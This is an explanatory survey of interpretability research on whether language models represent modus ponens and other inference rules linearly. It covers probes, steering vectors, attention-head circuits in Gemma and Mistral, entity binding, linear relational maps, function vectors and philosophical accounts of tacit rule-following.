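Even a direction that reliably tracks good reasoning may not improve that reasoning. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a model of only 3 million parameters, trained from scratch on an arithmetic puzzle. The model must combine six numbers to reach a target, writing out each step and backtracking from dead ends. At every step the researchers can calculate whether the target is still reachable, so they have exact labels for whether the reasoning is on track.

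Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be right. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random success above a random failure, rose to about 0.94 by the end of the text. It was also above chance early in the text, which may partly reflect how hard each puzzle is. Nwadike and colleagues built steering vectors from the probes, from differences in means, and by optimising a vector to make correct answers more likely. They tried the vectors at many positions, layers and strengths.

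None of the methods helped consistently. In the attention-head experiments, a directly optimised vector gave the best result for final answers, correcting 5 of 256 and making 3 correct ones wrong. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a result at least this good would occur 36 per cent of the time. The difference-in-means vector corrected 5 and spoiled 4. Steering all 22 heads with the probe vectors corrected 3 and spoiled 7.

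Nwadike and colleagues suggest that correctness may need non-linear methods. A simpler possible explanation is that a direction for "this is on track" represents an assessment of the reasoning so far, and strengthening it does not supply the missing step. Failing to improve reasoning by strengthening the direction is therefore weak evidence against a linear encoding.

### Controls for a modus ponens feature

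Suppose someone reports a direction for modus ponens. The texts below separate the rule from the words that usually accompany it. The last column shows the response of a crude detector that is active whenever a text contains both "if" and "so".

| Text | Modus ponens? | "If" and "so" detector |
|---|---|---|
| If Mary was there, Sue was there. Mary was there. So Sue was there. | Yes | Active |
| If Mary was there, Sue was there. Sue was there. So Mary was there. | No | Active |
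| If Sue was there, Mary was there. Sue was there. So Mary was there. | Yes | Active |
| If Sue was there, Mary was there. Mary was there. So Sue was there. | No | Active |
| Mary's presence guaranteed Sue's. Mary was there. Sue was there. | Yes | Inactive |
| If the flugel was blimmed, it was zargled. It was blimmed. So it was zargled. | Yes | Active |
| Si Marie était là, Sue était là. Marie était là. Donc Sue était là. | Yes | Inactive |
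| If you see Mary, say hello. So far nobody has seen Sue. | No | Active |

The detector is right in three of the eight cases, but it could still look excellent on a dataset of ordinary arguments and unrelated web text.

The first four texts contain the same words the same number of times, so word counts cannot distinguish the valid ones. With only the first two, an experimenter could end up with a probe for whether the text ends in "Sue was there". With all four, neither the order of the names in the conditional nor their order in the last two sentences is enough to identify the valid texts, because validity depends on whether the two orders match.

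The version with "guaranteed" tests whether the feature needs "if" or a conclusion marker. Eight of Kean and Boix-Adsera's 14 template families contain no "if", and one uses "guarantees", but all their arguments were in English and had a conclusion marker such as "hence" or "it follows that". Nonsense words remove plausibility as a cue. The French version tests whether the feature depends on English vocabulary, though a failure would be weak evidence if the model's French is poor. The last text tests whether the feature stays inactive when the typical words appear without an inference.

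These controls do not distinguish a feature for modus ponens from one for valid arguments in general, so the feature should also be inactive on modus tollens. A detector that only checks whether the second sentence repeats the clause after "if" would pass the first four tests, so the second sentence should sometimes paraphrase that clause, as in "Mary attended".

Research on other features shows that this kind of test is practical. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists similar controls for probes of moral judgement: paraphrasing the test sentences, swapping words so that they point the wrong way, and leaving certain words out of training. In its own pairs, the morally loaded verb is the same in both halves, so the probe has to use the context. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) made the probability of a sentence conflict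 with its grammaticality, and the accuracy of its linear probes fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model. A linear feature can therefore still track an abstract property of sentences when the obvious cue points the other way.

### What defenders of reasoning features can reply

Defenders can accept that a feature responds to "therefore" and deny that this discredits it. People write such words where they draw conclusions, so a model that represents inference should often do so most strongly at those words. Ma and colleagues do not treat words and reasoning as opposites either. The defense works if the feature is also active when the inference occurs without the word, but Ma and colleagues did not test most of their features in a way that could show such a partial connection.

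A stronger reply is that the sparse autoencoder may be at fault. In the example with a cue of strength 1, the activation contains about as much reasoning as cue, and the penalty on strengths removes nearly all of the reasoning. A search through the autoencoder's features then fails even though the information is present. Ma and colleagues say that their results leave open whether reasoning is spread over many features, mixed with cues, or encoded non-linearly. Only the first two possibilities are compatible with the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis.

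Defenders can also point to the Abstractors of Maraia and colleagues, which transfer from English to nine other languages, a result that English connectives cannot explain. Gains varied by model. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, Gemma-3-12B improved from 58.0 to 79.0 on their bias-adjusted score, while Mistral-7B improved only from 47.6 to 53.0. Because the Abstractors are non-linear, however, this transfer does not show that validity lies along a single direction.

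## How attention heads carry out an if–then inference

To conclude that Sue was at the wedding, a model must check that the second premise, "Mary was at the wedding", repeats the clause after "if". That clause can be about anything, so a detector for Mary would not be enough. Attention heads can compare any two clauses. Researchers have found small groups of heads that pick out the relevant conditional, look up its antecedent and pass the result on.

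### Matching as a product of two vectors

An attention head computes three vectors for each token, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's activation by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. To determine how much token i copies from an earlier token j, the head computes a score

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q hᵢ) · (W_K hⱼ)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two activations. It exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, which turns them into weights that add up to 1. The head's output at token i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

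The attention score is bilinear, meaning that it multiplies two activations and is linear in each when the other is fixed. Suppose a model stores "Mary was there" as (1, 0) and "Tom was there" as (0, 1). Let p be the antecedent of a conditional and q the second premise.

| Antecedent p | Second premise q | p · q | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary (1, 0) | Mary (1, 0) | 1 | Yes |
| Mary (1, 0) | Tom (0, 1) | 0 | No |
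| Tom (0, 1) | Mary (1, 0) | 0 | No |
| Tom (0, 1) | Tom (0, 1) | 1 | Yes |

No linear probe on these four numbers can separate the matches from the mismatches, because this is the exclusive-or problem again. Thresholding p · q at 0.5 separates them.

A fixed direction can detect a match if the conditional never changes. If every text in an experiment begins "If Mary was there", for example, a probe only has to check whether the first entry of q is above 0.5. A researcher who tested only one conditional might therefore conclude that matching is linear. In an attention head, the query plays the role of the probe's weight vector, but the model computes the query from the text, so the same head can test for Mary in one text and for a flugel in the next.

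Suppose a text contains two conditionals, "If Mary was there, Sue was there" and "If Tom was there, Ann was there". Earlier layers have copied each antecedent to the end of its sentence, where the antecedent provides the key and the consequent provides the value. The query and key matrices multiply every dot product by 20. A neutral token, such as the first in the text, gets a score of 18 whatever the premise is. This requires one more coordinate, which is the same in every query. If the model stores "Sue was there" as (0.6, 0.8), the head has the following attention weights, in per cent.

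| Second premise | Scores (Mary's conditional, Tom's conditional, neutral token) | Weight on "Sue was there" | Weight on "Ann was there" | Weight on neutral token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary was there | 20, 0, 18 | 88 | 0 | 12 |
| Tom was there | 0, 20, 18 | 0 | 88 | 12 |
| Sue was there | 12, 16, 18 | 0 | 12 | 88 |

Given "Mary was there", the head mostly retrieves "Sue was there", which is modus ponens. Given "Sue was there", it mostly retrieves nothing, so it avoids the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The 12 per cent weight on Ann is interference caused by the overlap between the vectors for Sue and Tom, and it would usually be smaller in a space of thousands of dimensions. A head that took its keys from the consequents and its values from the antecedents would commit the fallacy by retrieving "Mary was there" from "Sue was there". In this example, the matrices determine whether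 the head carries out the valid inference or the fallacy, and a probe on activations does not examine them.

The head's output is close to the value vector for "Sue was there". A linear probe can therefore read the conclusion from the residual stream after this layer, although the comparison that led to it was not linear.

### Four kinds of heads in Gemma-2-9B

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) traced a computation of this kind in the pretrained models Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. Each problem has two conditionals, three facts and a question. In one example, the conditionals are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the facts are that A and D are true and B is false, and the question asks for the truth value of C. The expected answer is a short proof that cites the relevant fact ("A is true"), then the conditional, and concludes that C is true. If the question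 is about E, the proof starts with D, and the inference is plain modus ponens.

On the "or" version of the task, Mistral-7B correctly answered 96 per cent of the questions about E and 70 per cent of those about C when the prompt included six solved examples. Gemma-2-9B, with four examples, reached about 83 per cent. Both models did worse when "and" replaced "or", so the circuit analysis covers them only on the "or" version. For Gemma-2-27B, which had to solve both versions, the paper reports 86 per cent accuracy in the main text but "nearly perfect" accuracy in the appendix.

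D was true in every question about E. If D had been false, the expected answer would have been "undetermined", because concluding that E is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Mistral's 96 per cent therefore shows that it applies modus ponens, but not that it avoids this fallacy.

When the models got an "or" problem wrong, their first letter was always wrong, for example B instead of A. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues therefore studied the model just before it writes that letter. They ran each problem once with the question about C and once with the question about E, which changes the correct first letter from A to D. Then they copied one head's output from the second run into the first and measured how far the model's preference moved from A to D, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is a complete switch. A few heads had large effects. The MLPs mostly scored below 0.1, except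 for the one in the first layer.

In Gemma-2-9B, the circuit has 13 heads of four kinds, which act in sequence:

- Rule-locating heads act at the letter in the question. One of them, in layer 19, puts over 85 per cent of its attention on the conclusion of the conditional that ends in that letter.
- Mover heads act at the colon after which the model writes its answer. The main one, in layer 23, puts about half of its attention on the letter in the question, five times as much as on any other token, and brings the information gathered there to the colon.
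- Fact-processing heads also act at the colon. A typical one, in layer 26, puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the sentence that states the relevant fact.
- Decision heads put most of their attention on the letter that the model is about to write. For the main one, in layer 30, the share is about 80 per cent when the model is right.

These shares cover only the final problem, not the solved examples. To test whether the 13 heads are enough, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues fixed every other head to its output from the run with the other question, so that only the 13 could respond to the actual question. The next table gives the model's preference for the correct letter as a fraction of its normal size. A value of −1 means the model preferred the other question's answer as strongly as it normally prefers the correct one.

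| Heads free to respond | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Circuit without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Circuit without mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |

An attention score is a product of a query and a key, and both matter in the rule-locating heads. Their queries come from the question, and patching them changes the answer. To test the keys, the researchers swapped the two conditionals in the prompt, which leaves the correct answer unchanged, and then ran the original prompt with keys from the swapped one. Patching the keys of these heads weakened the model's preference for the right letter the most. The heads match the letter in the question to the conclusion of a conditional, so the circuit works backwards,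 from C to "A or B implies C" and then to the fact about A. The model still has to find that A is true, so it is not affirming the consequent.

The evidence for these steps is good, but the circuit is only part of the mechanism. It explains how the model picks the fact to cite, but not how it later gets from "D is true" and "D implies E" to "E is true". Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B reuse their rule-locating and decision heads when they go on to cite the conditional. The main experiment also detects only heads whose output depends on the question, so it can't detect earlier processing of the conditionals and facts, which is the same in both runs. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues describe the models as lazy because the circuit becomes active mainly after the question, but they accept that lower layers may already have processed the text heavily. They also let all MLPs run freely, so the 13 heads alone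 do not produce the 94 per cent.

Mistral-7B has a similar circuit of 14 heads, with some sharper attention patterns. One of its rule-locating heads puts 93 per cent of its attention on the correct conclusion. Gemma-2-27B has the same four kinds of heads, although the researchers analysed it less fully because they lacked computing power. It also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or", which help it cite the correct fact when "or" in the conditional is changed to "and". Some of its fact-processing heads affect the output directly rather than through the decision heads.

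A three-layer transformer trained only on these puzzles solved them all but mixed the steps together. As in the example with Mary and Tom, a linear probe could recover the result of the matching: when the question was about E, the probe could already read the correct first letter after the second layer.

These circuits may not carry over to models that learn to reason at length. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) examined models after further training on mathematics and described "reasoning heads" that mattered very little in the base model but became critical after the training. An earlier study of entity tracking found that fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing mechanisms, so the outcome seems to depend on the task and the type of training.

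### Keeping each antecedent with its consequent

A text with several conditionals requires the model to keep track of which consequent belongs to which antecedent. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this problem with simpler pairs. One text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. They found that the models mark both members of a pair with a tag, which they call a binding ID. For the country a in pair k, the activation is approximately

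Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) depends only on the country and b(k) only on the pair. The names have tags of their own, which correspond to those of the countries.

In LLaMA-30B, they estimated the difference between two tags by averaging over many texts. They added it to one country's activation and subtracted it from the other's, which should swap the tags. The model then placed Alice in Bangkok, and its accuracy on the original text fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the names' tags as well brought accuracy back to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

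The tags are a linear representation in the sense of Elhage and colleagues, because the model stores them by addition. To use them, the model has to compare tags to find the country whose tag corresponds to Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads do this, since attention scores can measure the distance between tags. Even if a probe could read every tag, whether two tags belong together would still depend on a product, as in the table with Mary and Tom.

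Tags of this kind would let a model apply a conditional in two steps. It would first match the premise "Mary was there" to the antecedent, then use the antecedent's tag to find the consequent, "Sue was there", which has a matching tag. Feng and Steinhardt did not test conditionals, but the tags they studied transferred between tasks. On texts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33 per cent accuracy, the model scored 71 per cent on the capitals task with tags taken from a task about coloured shapes, and 88 per cent with the capitals task's own tags. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used another mechanism.

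*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, reports that retrieving an item by its pair's position in the order works well near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models combine this method with a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through its partner, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item. A study of modus ponens would therefore need to vary the number and order of the conditionals, because a model could handle the first and the fifth differently.

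### Stages from the facts to the answer

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues studied at which layers each part of a problem matters to the model. They used 20,000 pairs of problems in 11 categories, such as De Morgan's laws and absorption ("P and (P or Q)" is equivalent to P). In a typical problem, A is true, B is false, C is "not A or not B", and the model has to say whether C is true. None of the categories is an if–then rule, but the model still has to match the A in the expression to the A in the facts, the kind of match that modus ponens requires.

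The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. At each layer, they replaced the head and MLP outputs for one part of the problem with an average over the prompt, and measured how much the model's support for the correct answer dropped. The facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the query in late layers. This order might follow the order of the text, so they also tested prompts with the expression and the query before the facts. The stages kept their order, though the effect of the facts peaked one or two layers later, and the pattern held in all four models. But the stages overlap and some early layers affect every part, so only the relative order of the stages is meaningful.

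Within the middle layers, causal influence moved from the tokens that state truth values to the tokens that refer to the variables. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a lookup like the one that Feng and Steinhardt describe. They call it universal, but report that it is clear in Qwen3, weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral. The late layers still depended on the truth-value tokens, especially in harder problems (the average correlation with difficulty was 0.449). The models therefore seem to return to the premises when they cannot finish the computation in one pass.

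The heads that carry out these steps mark boundaries between clauses, gather information within a clause, or retrieve truth values. Ablating the leading heads of all three kinds cut the accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 94.8 to 53.0 per cent, which is close to guessing. Ablating other heads did not reduce accuracy. In Llama, ablating any of the three kinds reduced accuracy to about the same level, and in Mistral, ablating even random heads reduced it. The evidence for specialised heads is therefore much stronger in Qwen3 than in Llama or Mistral.

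All these results come from problems that the model solved in both the original version and a version with the opposite answer. When the facts came first, Qwen3-8B solved 75 per cent of these pairs, but Llama solved only 38 per cent and Mistral 35 per cent. Llama was right on just 64 per cent of these true-or-false questions, so some of the pairs it solved were probably lucky guesses. Because the study used only solved pairs, it also cannot show what happens inside a model that makes an error, which is where one would look to find out whether fallacies and valid inferences use the same heads.

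Circuit studies of other tasks have found a similar division of work. According to Chen and colleagues, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) separated a circuit for syllogisms into parts that retrieve the premises and parts that assemble the conclusion. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how models learn an abstract rule from examples in the prompt. According to the student thesis *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), they found mechanisms that turn the items into abstract variables, infer a rule over the variables, and apply it to a new case. Turning items into variables would explain how a model can reason about flugels, because a mechanism that works on "the same item as before" does not depend on what the item is.

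### The tortoise's notebook

In all these circuits, the conditional is in the text and the activations carry information about it, but modus ponens itself is only in what the heads do. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* shows why a rule of inference must at some point be applied, not just stated as another premise. The tortoise accepts every premise Achilles writes down, including those stating that the conclusion follows, but never accepts the conclusion, so the list of premises grows without end.

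The usual lesson drawn from Carroll's dialogue is that a logical system needs rules of inference as well as axioms (Platonic Realms, *Carroll's Paradox*). The philosopher Peter Winch drew a broader lesson about people, that learning to infer "is learning to do something" (quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*). Nobody replied to the dialogue during Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's introduction to it, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017), but philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

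Lewis Carroll's tortoise has Achilles write down a rule of inference as an extra premise. One can do the same with a language model by adding "If D implies E and D is true, then E is true" to one of the "A implies B" prompts. The model has to process this sentence like any other conditional. Some heads have to find it, others have to check that both parts of its antecedent hold, and the model still has to write "E is true". The sentence may help, as instructions often do, but only because the model already has machinery that can apply a conditional. Similarly, a direction in activation space that encodes modus ponens does nothing unless later layers respond to it in the right way.

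The regress shows that a stored rule is not enough for inference, but it doesn't rule out a model having one. A logic student can define modus ponens, recognise and name the pattern, and also draw the conclusion without consulting the definition. A model could do both as well, but only experiments can establish whether it does.

### Explicit rules, tacit rules and mere conformity

Smith distinguishes explicit representation, a stored rule, from tacit representation, a mere disposition to act in line with the rule. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a middle position, for which he uses the word "tacit", and Budding (2025) applies it to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* In Davies's sense, a system has tacit knowledge of modus ponens if it stores no statement of the rule but has an internal structure that causes the behaviour the rule describes. A system merely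 conforms to the rule if its outputs agree with it, whatever happens inside.

Conformity to a rule is weak evidence that a model follows it, because the same outputs can fit several rules. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts cats from dogs, which could be following a rule about ears or one about pupils. In the "D implies E" problems, D was always true, so correct answers fit both modus ponens and the rule "give E the same truth value as D", which amounts to denying the antecedent when D is false. Outputs on those problems don't distinguish the two rules, but an intervention on the circuit might.

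Davies requires three things for tacit knowledge of a rule. The internal states must be describable in terms of their meaning, they must have syntactic structure, and the process must be causally systematic, which roughly means that one common mechanism produces all the inferences the rule covers. Davies thought that neural networks could not meet these conditions, but Budding argues that transformers can, and that there is preliminary evidence that some do. For example, after researchers changed a model's stored location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower, so the edit also affected related answers.

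### Whether the circuit represents the rule

The evidence in this section is about whether models represent modus ponens in the sense of carrying out the inference. Some philosophers would say a circuit that does this represents the rule, and others would say it only follows the rule.

The first reason to call it a representation is its generality. There are 7,893,600 ways to choose five different letters in order for one of these problems, even before counting truth values, so a model that had memorised answers would need separate entries for an enormous number of cases. Instead, the same small circuit works for whatever letters the researchers draw, the models reuse parts of it within a proof, and similar circuits exist in models with different training. Knowing the circuit also lets researchers predict what an intervention will do, which a description of the outputs alone would not. This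 comes close to what Davies meant by a common mechanism.

Carroll's regress strengthens this case. If only a stored statement counted as representing a rule, no reasoner could represent all the rules it uses. Budding also points out that whether knowledge is tacit or explicit can depend on the observer. If researchers can in principle locate and describe a rule in a network, the knowledge is tacit only in the sense that finding it takes special tools. By that standard, a full account of a modus ponens circuit would show that the rule is explicit in the network.

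The opposite case rests on what representations are for. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out four conditions that together are enough for an internal state R of a system to represent a feature z: R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind this behaviour. Yetman measures information as mutual information,

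I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

where H(R) is the entropy of R, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and H(R | z) is the entropy that remains once z is known. The circuit's weights are the same for every text. Their entropy is therefore zero, and so is the information they carry about anything that varies from text to text.

The activations in the circuit vary, and some plausibly meet all four conditions. After the rule-locating heads have acted, the activation at the letter in the question carries information about which conditional is relevant. Later heads use this information, and patching the activation changes the answer as its content predicts. So the model represents that "A or B implies C" is the relevant conditional, and probably that A is true. Modus ponens is how it gets from these representations to its answer. No activation can carry information about the rule of inference in a set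 of problems where that rule never changes.

Yetman's conditions are not meant to be necessary, so a circuit that fails them could still represent the rule. Yetman also says that one thing can carry information about another by sharing its structure, as a map does with a city. One could therefore argue that the circuit represents the rule, since its steps match the parts of the inference. But any process that follows the rule step by step would match it in this way, and Yetman wants a notion of representation that excludes states that merely stand between input and output.

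Another reason to doubt that the circuit represents modus ponens is that it may be unable to misrepresent it. Yetman discusses Harding's (2023) proposal that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it could, in principle, misrepresent it. When Mistral begins a proof with B although B is false, we can say that it has misrepresented a fact. It is much less clear how the circuit could misrepresent modus ponens. A feature that labels arguments as modus ponens could do so by activating on an argument that affirms the consequent. However, Yetman rejects Harding's condition because a mostly wrong map can still guide a driver who uses only the roads it shows correctly.

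A circuit may also only approximate modus ponens. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, had language models learn invented words such as "wudsy" from labelled objects, where the hidden rule might be "blue or small, but not both". The models fitted human answers at least as well as Bayesian programs with built-in logical operators. Their predictions about the rules people infer differed from those of the programs, so Loo and colleagues think it unlikely that the models merely implement such programs. They raise the possibility that networks use operators that work like the classical ones only for some inputs, or whose conclusions depend partly on content. A modus ponens circuit of this kind would follow the rule on letters and fail on other material.

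Another objection is that the heads may not be specific to logic. Finding the item that goes with a given letter and copying its partner is also useful for addresses, recipes and family trees. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues always used the word "implies", so their results can't rule this out. A direct test would replace "D implies E" with "D precedes E", which doesn't let anyone infer E from D, and repeat the patching. If patching the same heads had the same effect, they would be a general mechanism for following links in a text, and the model's grasp of implication would have to come from something else. If some heads responded to "implies", "if" and "whenever" but not to "precedes", they would be the best candidates for a representation of the rule. This second outcome is plausible because some heads in Gemma-2-27B attend to "and" and "or", which shows that a circuit can be sensitive to logical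 words.

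## Inference rules as transformations between activations

If modus ponens is a transformation from an activation for "Mary was there" to one for "Sue was there", researchers should not expect to find it as a point or a direction. A transformation can also be linear, and researchers have measured how close some of the transformations inside language models are to linear. Most of this work concerns facts, but it suggests what a linear rule would look like.

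### Linear maps for facts

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. When a model continues "Miles Davis plays the", it has an activation s at the end of the name in a middle layer, and an activation o in the last layer, from which it predicts "trumpet". The layers in between are highly non-linear. Hernandez and colleagues replaced them with a matrix W and a vector b:

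o ≈ Ws + b

To find W, they calculated how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly, and averaged the result over eight examples of the relation. The vector b is the average remaining difference between o and Ws. They then multiplied W by a constant greater than one, because the averages underestimated how much o changes.

They fitted such maps for 47 relations, mainly in the model GPT-J, and counted how often a map and the model gave the same most probable next word. The two agreed on most subjects for 48 per cent of the relations. The maps also worked in reverse. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, one adds W⁻¹(o′ − o) to s, where o′ is the final activation for the guitarist Cat Stevens. Other relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, had no good map, even on questions that the model answered correctly.

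When Hernandez and colleagues left out the matrix W and predicted o from s + b, agreement was much lower. Adding b shifts every musician by the same vector, just as one direction is supposed to lead from "king" to "queen". W can select the part of s that concerns instruments and ignore the rest. For relations between forms of a word, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that W works nearly as well without b. A relation can therefore be linear even if no single vector leads from each subject to its object, and a steering vector is the wrong tool for finding such a relation.

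### Which relations have a linear map

How closely these maps match the model varies widely between relations. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on OLMo-3-7B in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. The map from a country to its capital matched the model 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent for the map from a person to their father.

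They could predict much of this variation without using the relation. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "{} is known for", computed the average W for that prompt from other subjects of the same type, and checked how highly the result ranked the model's answer to the real question. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the fit of the linear map. The maps seem to work when the middle layers have already placed the answer in the subject's activation, so W only reads it out. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, since it predicts that a subject's embedding contains the answer to each relation as a component that a linear probe can read.

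A map can also fit well for uninteresting reasons. The map from a first name to a gender fits well because there are only two possible answers. The map from a person to a university fits better than the neutral prompt predicts, but the experiment compares only first tokens, and for 54 of 91 people the model's first token was "University". Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and the scaling factor using the same subjects they scored, so their figures for fit are somewhat too high.

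*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often a relation's subjects and objects occur together in the training data of OLMo and GPT-J. Relations whose subjects and objects occurred together more often on average were more likely to have a good linear map. Once the average passed a threshold, a good map was very likely even early in training.

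### Conditionals that a fixed map cannot hold

Modus ponens does not work this way. "Paris" can already be present in the activation for "France", because the model learned the connection in training. But nothing about Mary implies that Sue went to a wedding. That connection comes from the text, and the next text may connect Mary with Tom. One matrix W cannot turn "Mary was there" into "Sue was there" in the first text and into "Tom was there" in the second. Invented words such as "blimmed" and "zargled" have presumably never occurred together in training, yet Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B judge arguments with such words almost as well as arguments with ordinary words.

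A model could get round this by building a matrix from each text. Suppose that a text contains two conditionals, with antecedents a₁ and a₂ and consequents c₁ and c₂, and that the antecedents are perpendicular unit vectors. The matrix

M = c₁a₁ᵀ + c₂a₂ᵀ

turns a₁ into c₁ and a₂ into c₂. An attention head like the one in the example with Mary and Tom computes this product if one leaves out the step that converts its scores into weights. For a fixed set of conditionals, the step from premise to conclusion is then linear. As a function of the whole text it is not, because the premise gets multiplied by a matrix that also comes from the text. On this account, modus ponens would be the procedure for building M, which is the same for all texts, and no particular M would represent it.

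### Maps for hierarchies

Inferences such as the one from "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is an animal" depend on hierarchies of concepts. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps from child to parent in five hierarchies, with a separate map for each level. For example, one map leads from Japan to Eastern Asia, and another from Eastern Asia to Asia. They then inverted the maps to obtain a direction for each parent, such as "part of Asia". They trained the maps on some branches of a hierarchy and tested them on others. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

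They measured how often the direction with the largest inner product with the child's activation was the right parent's. They also subtracted the actual parent's direction, added another parent's, and checked whether the model then ranked the new parent above the actual one. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels.

| Hierarchy | Correct parent | Successful edit |
|---|---|---|
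| Places | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

When Sakata and colleagues applied one hierarchy's map to another, it often still identified the correct parent, but the edits mostly stopped working. For some pairs of hierarchies, they almost never succeeded. The model therefore seems to use something different to answer "Paris is part of" than to answer that a dolphin is a mammal, even though the relation is much the same.

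The hierarchies had a similar overall shape, with related concepts forming clusters and levels separating within each cluster. Sakata and colleagues compared the shapes with a method that doesn't require matching individual points. Distances between two hierarchies were typically 0.3 to 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a hierarchy and a set of ordinary nouns. But only the points for the hierarchies had passed through an inverted map of limited rank, so this processing may account for part of the resemblance.

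If the encoding of modus ponens behaved like these hierarchies, a probe trained on arguments about weddings would work on arguments about machines, but an intervention derived from the wedding arguments would not. Anyone claiming to have found a general map for the rule would need to show that both the probe and the intervention transfer.

### Function vectors

A vector can also represent a whole transformation if adding it to a model's activations makes the model carry out that transformation. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li et al., 2023) found such vectors by prompting models with examples of a task, such as a list of inputs with their outputs. A small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to a middle layer made the model perform the task on prompts that contained no examples.

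*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds the heads by first averaging each head's output over many prompts for a task. It then shuffles the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and runs the model with one head's output replaced by its average. A head scores highly if this replacement makes the model more likely to give the correct answer. The study averages the scores over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts for each.

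Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often contain information about which answers are possible, such as the names of cities, but that this information alone is not enough to reconstruct the vectors. Adding two function vectors sometimes produced a vector for a more complex task.

There seems to be no published function vector for modus ponens or any other deductive rule. The closest attempt is *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), which tries to construct one for understanding negated sentences and tests it on sentences the model has not seen. Negation is a logical operation, but it changes a single sentence rather than deriving a conclusion from premises.

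One could look for a modus ponens vector in the same way, by giving the model several solved arguments about flugels and then shuffling their conclusions. But the model could solve every example by copying the clause after "then". The prompts would also have to include arguments whose second premise is the consequent, where the correct answer is "nothing follows", and the vector would have to produce both kinds of answer in a prompt without examples.

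Even a successful vector would only select the task, and later layers would still do the matching and retrieval. The vector would linearly represent which operation to perform, but the operation itself could be highly non-linear.

### A hand-built if–then gate

In *The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation*, Kalajdzievski (2025) inserted rules into Mistral 7B by hand. The rules have the form "if the input has property P, behave in way Q", such as "if the request is harmful, refuse". Each rule needs two vectors and a threshold.

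1. To detect P, take the average activation over texts with P and remove the part that points along the average for texts without P. The result, scaled to length 1, is p.
2. Choose the threshold b that best separates the two sets of texts when applied to p · h, where h is the activation of a text.
3. To produce Q, take texts with P and subtract the average activation where the model failed to behave in way Q from the average where it did. The result is q.
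4. In one middle layer, add q · σ(p · h − b) to the activation, where σ is 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. A further constant sets the strength of q.

The gate reads P with a weighted sum and writes Q by adding a vector. Both operations are linear, but the threshold between them is not. Each MLP neuron has the same structure, usually with a smoother function in place of the threshold, so an ordinary model has the components needed to learn such gates.

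Kalajdzievski used 100 training examples per rule. The linear version leaves out the threshold and adds q multiplied by p · h.

| Task | Unmodified model | With gate | Linear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an answer contains a hallucination | 53.3 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| Decline questions that the given text cannot answer | 61.8 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Refuse harmful requests that end with a false start of compliance | 61.7 | 85.0 | 94.8 |

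For the second task, the unmodified model declined to answer only 17 of the unanswerable questions in the training set, and those were enough to estimate q. The activations evidently contained usable directions for "the text does not answer this" and for declining, but the model rarely connected the two.

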